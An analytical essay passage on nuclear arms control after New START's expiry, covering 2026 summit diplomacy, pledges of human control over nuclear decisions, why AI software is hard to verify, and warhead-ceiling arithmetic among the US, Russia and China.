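New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, took effect in 2011. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. SIPRI's counts of deployed warheads are higher than 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

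The treaty let each side make ten short-notice visits a year to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. Cheating on a scale that mattered was therefore very risky. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on a fifth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one.

The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would respect the limits and continue announcing missile launches under an older agreement. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The two governments never formally agreed to this, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

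Satellite images can still show how many silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. If a country has 300 missiles that carry two warheads each but have room for four, a cautious rival will now plan for 1,200 warheads instead of 600. Trump wants a "new, improved and modernised" deal that includes China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the United States, Russia and China are all trying to fill what they see as gaps in their deterrents, including by deploying more strategic weapons.

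### Promises about human control

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly taken this position. Neither government had to concede much, since neither wanted to let a computer make that decision.

Kimball considers the principle of human control necessary but insufficient. Governments have no agreed definition of human control and no way to hold one another to it. A president with 90 seconds to approve an AI-written plan would satisfy the wording of the pledge. Arguably, so would the Soviet Perimeter system, which left the last step to a crew in a bunker.

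Kimball wants the nuclear powers to make a formal, preferably binding, commitment and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. He also wants them to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Outsiders could hardly check a firebreak without seeing the command software, which every military guards closely. A slower retaliation plan is easier to confirm if it involves a physical measure, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. But a country that put the warheads back on its missiles in a crisis would alarm its rival, and one that relies on launching its silo missiles on warning would refuse to separate them.

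### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their meetings in Beijing and Washington produced agreements to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. After the Washington meeting in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement, China called the dialogue an AI dialogue.

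A communication channel between rivals could help if one side's AI system broke into the other's network by accident. The system's owner could explain the intrusion before the victim mistook it for an attack. The victim would still have to believe the explanation, which might be easier if the two sides were already in regular contact.

Dialogue could be enough to stop a race for AGI if each government would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. In a December 2025 newsletter, RAND suggested that the competition could instead be a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would then do better by racing, whatever the other did, so the two governments would also need a way to detect and punish cheating.

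In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also announced a plan for "strategic stability" but gave no details or timetable. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the two leaders met.

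Putin joined Trump and Xi for the first three-way summit of the largest nuclear powers. All three governments published versions of the resulting declaration, which differ mainly in the order of the names, according to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026). Its best-known line, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, comes from a 1984 speech by Reagan. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly adopted the line in 1985. In January 2022, the three countries signed a statement with Britain and France that included it, and the text appears in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after that statement and went on to make repeated nuclear threats.

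The only new step was the promised dialogue on nuclear risks, which still has no date. According to The Korea Times, Putin admitted that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it. Officials are to stay in contact, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Nuclear inspectors can usually check compliance by measuring something. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked like it from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector, because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. Any trained expert could check the detector's reading.

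AI has no equivalent test. Researchers are trying to predict what an AI system will do from its internal calculations, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept. A program can also be copied in minutes and hidden on a disk. Even if inspectors confirmed that a military computer contained nothing forbidden, its owner could install a forbidden program the next day. Private companies also improve their systems every few months, so limits that took years to negotiate might be out of date before anyone signed them.

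Sensors are somewhat easier to limit than software, because other countries can see satellites in orbit and estimate what they photograph. But farmers, insurers and shipping companies buy the same pictures, so a ban would be very unpopular. A country could instead promise not to hunt missile submarines in certain waters, such as the Barents Sea. To prove a violation, the other side would have to detect the intruder and might have to reveal how it did so.

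A state also has a strong reason to hide how well it can find its rival's weapons. If American inspectors learned that a Chinese program recognised nine launchers in ten, the United States would start developing the method that had concealed the tenth. If the program recognised none, the inspection would reveal China's weakness. The rival therefore has to guess how well the program works, and is likely to assume the worst.

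Vaynman and Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, propose an indirect solution in which leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that requires military AI to look different from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware or a watermark that others could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of large markets. Members would have more to lose by cheating openly, but a military could still copy a civilian program onto an unmarked computer. Armed forces that already buy commercial AI would resist the separation because it would cost them money and slow them down.

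It may be more practical to limit the visible equipment that a disarming strike requires. Software that finds every launcher is of little use without enough accurate missiles to hit them quickly, or enough interceptors to stop the missiles fired by launchers that survive. Inspectors can count missiles, and observers can use telescopes to count interceptors in orbit. Such limits would not reveal what the software could do, but they would reduce the harm if a state misjudged it.

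### Why the weaker state may refuse

Transparency is most dangerous to a state with few weapons. Suppose a state hides 100 missiles among 300 silos, and an attacker has 600 warheads of the middling accuracy used in the earlier silo example. If the attacker does not know which silos are full, it must send two warheads to every silo, and has less than a 2 per cent chance of destroying all 100 missiles. If the state declares which silos are full, the attacker can send six warheads to each of those and has about a 99 per cent chance of destroying all the missiles. The declaration would do far less harm to a state that also had many submarines at sea.

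Inspectors could check how many missiles a state had without learning where all of them were. If the state declared 100 missiles spread among 300 silos, inspectors who opened 30 silos at random would expect to find about ten missiles, but about 20 if the state had secretly built another 100. The state could then move its missiles around, as the United States planned to do with the MX. This is slow and expensive, though, and the inspected state would have to trust that the inspectors were not also collecting information for an attack.

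Numerical limits raise a separate problem. The table applies three simple rules to SIPRI's estimates of stockpiles.

| Rule | United States | Russia | China | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | China would accept permanent inferiority |
| Cut every stockpile by half | 1,850 | 2,200 | 310 | China might lose its ability to retaliate |
| The same ceiling for all | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | The United States would face two equal rivals, and China could keep building |

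China argues that its arsenal is too small for three-way reductions, and the second row supports this argument. Suppose that a fifth of China's warheads would survive an American first strike and could all reach the United States. They would face the 180 long-range surface interceptors in CBO's version of Golden Dome, each working 55 per cent of the time. With today's stockpile, 124 warheads would survive and about 42 would get through. If the stockpile were halved, 62 would survive and only about six would get through, which is a drop of more than four-fifths in the number getting through.

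China also gains from delay. The Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, so it can negotiate from a stronger position later. The United States and Russia have less reason to wait, but neither will want to make deep cuts while China is free to expand. A limit on interceptors would make a limit on warheads safer for China to accept, but it would require Trump to restrict Golden Dome.
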